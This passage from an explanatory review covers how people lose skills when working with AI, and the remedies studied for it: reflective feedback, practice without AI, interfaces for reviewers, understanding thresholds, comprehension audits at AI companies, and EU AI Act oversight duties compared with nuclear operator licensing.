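In the same experiment, some people with the assistant also got a short AI-written comment after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and it suggested something to notice on later problems, but it didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others got points that depended on how much help they had used. A correct answer earned 10 points without AI or with guidance only, 5 after a request for an intermediate result, and 1 after a request for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

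| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and comments | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, comments and points | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with comments averaged about 66% on the test, while the two AI groups without comments averaged 60%. Maier and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at 3%, but they used a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives 6%. The groups with comments scored about the same as people who had practised without AI.

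The points led people to use the assistant less, but most of their remaining requests were for full answers, and their test scores didn't improve. A penalty for using help may discourage good questions as well as lazy ones.

Comments like these are easy to add and don't restrict the assistant. But people saw only ten of them in one session, and someone who gets one after every task for a year may stop reading them. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) gives a little evidence that good habits can last after people stop using the tool that taught them. In this small study, graduate students who had worked with a questioning tutor understood more when they later used a language model on their own. The researchers call this conclusion tentative.

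### Regular work without AI

Tsim and colleagues think deskilling is, at least in principle, the simplest of AI's harms to remedy, because people can go back to the practice that AI displaced. This is plausible, since pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more precisely, and people who practise recalling something remember it longer. But neither finding comes from an experiment in which researchers gave some professionals regular days without AI and compared them with colleagues who had no such days.

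Alternating between working with AI and working without it has had mixed results. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese colonoscopy studies did this, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive, working without AI on some days might not have been enough to help. They would also have needed a reason to search as carefully as before.

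What people practise matters. A developer would probably learn more about supervision by looking for a fault that a colleague had planted in the AI's code than by spending an afternoon writing simple loops without AI, since she could look those up.

Working without AI occasionally reduces a developer's output only slightly. Half a day every two weeks is 5% of her time. If AI makes her twice as fast, she loses 2.5% of her output, and if it makes her eight times as fast, she loses about 4.4%. The loss can't exceed 5%, however good the AI gets. An employer could reasonably accept this as insurance, but would find it harder to accept the larger loss from a trainee, who may need to do half her work unaided for several years.

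Periodic tests without AI would show whether people are practicing enough, and taking them would also be useful practice. An employer should start testing before staff get the AI, to have a baseline for later scores.

### What an interface can do for a supervisor

Good habits are hard to keep up if supervision is dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

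The tutors had enough time and freedom, but found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them, so the assistant's instructions changed only once. The tutors also disagreed about what they were trying to achieve. One tutor noticed that what seemed a problem in one chat seemed right in another.

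After two months, the researchers made six changes, mostly new interface features. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also save conversations for later, message students and receive comments on their own reviews, and they saw the assistant change once in response to their feedback. Afterwards, all but one felt more competent at the task, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

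Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can make reviewing less monotonous, but someone in charge has to define what counts as a good answer, or each reviewer will apply a different standard. They also point out that learning from an AI can conflict with supervising it. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but a supervisor who learns the subject from an AI may come to share its mistakes.

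This study examines whether people can tolerate the work, not how well they do it. It didn't count the errors the tutors caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The traffic-light trial with physicians is better evidence about catching errors because it measured their diagnoses.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Employers can't tell from any of these remedies how much understanding is enough. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person must understand about a task to supervise an AI that does it. They must be able to find faults in plausible-looking output, rebuild the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking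 another.

A developer above the threshold may have forgotten a language's syntax, but she knows what the program assumes and how it can fail. To check this, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug and asking her to diagnose it without AI. Doctors would review patient charts with planted errors. If someone falls below the threshold, the employer can change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or make someone else responsible.

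Lin and colleagues warn that checks such as asking people to state their assumptions can become a formality. People who must do this before every request will soon type the same sentence each time, and those whose employer rewards only speed will focus on speed rather than understanding. The researchers recommend saving the checks for unusual or important tasks.

The weakest part of the proposal is the threshold. Lin and colleagues argue in a position paper that supervision tends to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below some level, but they don't measure this level for any job. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, intermediate programmers fixed more of the silent faults than beginners and fewer than advanced programmers. That looks more like a gradual change than a collapse, though the groups were small. An employer may still need a pass mark, but would have to choose it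 by deciding how many missed errors are acceptable.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want to apply this idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Staff could use software to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They would get too little notice to cram, so that the auditors could learn what they understood when they approved the work.

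The auditors examine the team as a whole. For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer questions, and how much that person needs to know depends on the aspect.

| Level | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

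Because no one knows much about why AI models behave as they do, the last level doesn't require staff to understand this better than the rest of the field does.

A team can pass the audit, pass on condition that it closes a gap by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the team's work until the team fixes the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and audit results must not hurt anyone's performance review. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to work more carefully if they know an audit is possible. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

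Auditors can't question everyone, so they would examine a sample. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits are 99% likely to find a failure, but when only 5% would fail, reaching the same likelihood takes 90. Finding one failure reveals little about how common failures are, though, because one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to almost 30%.

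No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff about 150. A large AI company could easily spare those hours, but staff would need even more time to understand work they would otherwise just approve. If AI has multiplied their output by eight, they may have to slow down a great deal to pass, while competitors without audits could keep working at full speed.

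Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. Planting faults in AI-written code would help here too. If teams that pass the audit also find more of these faults than teams that fail, the audit measures something useful for supervision. If they don't, it may mainly measure how good people are at oral exams.

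OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

### Article 14 and nuclear operators

Lawmakers have so far asked for less. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that grades students or ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and overrule or stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

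These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand. They contrast it with rules that certify people, such as the licensing of nuclear operators. In the United States, each reactor operator must pass a written exam and an operating test to get a personal licence. To keep working, operators have to pass further tests and work a minimum number of shifts at the controls every quarter. The nuclear rules include two remedies that Article 14 lacks, regular practice and periodic testing.

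The comparison with nuclear operators is limited because engineers understand the machines those operators are tested on, while nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer. But an examiner wouldn't need that explanation to test whether someone can supervise an AI. A hospital could show a doctor 20 of an AI's diagnoses, five of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones she rejects and how many right ones she keeps. This would cost far less than licensing a nuclear operator and would test what patients need her to do.

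### Skills people can afford to lose

All these remedies take time, and some skills may not be worth that time. Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* calls abstraction "a license to forget". Good tools hide details so that people can think about something else. Drivers don't need to know how an engine works, and programmers stopped working with punched cards long ago.

This is a good argument for forgetting many things, including most syntax, but it depends on how reliable the tool is and who deals with its failures. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor. Few programmers can read those instructions, and they rarely need to, because compilers seldom make mistakes and specialists repair them when they do. By contrast, an AI that writes a billing program from a one-line request has to guess what the request left out, such as how to treat refunds. If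 it guesses wrong, the person who approved the program is usually responsible for noticing.

Lin and colleagues argue that people should be responsible only for what they can control. An employer shouldn't hold people responsible for work they can't check, and if it lets them lose a skill they need for checking, it has to assign the checking to someone else. For example, a hospital could let its doctors forget how to calculate a child's dose by hand if a pharmacist checked every prescription. The pharmacist would then have to keep the skill, and the hospital would have to test the pharmacist instead of the doctors. If the hospital later replaced the pharmacist's check with a second AI, it would still need someone who could calculate the dose when the two AIs disagreed.
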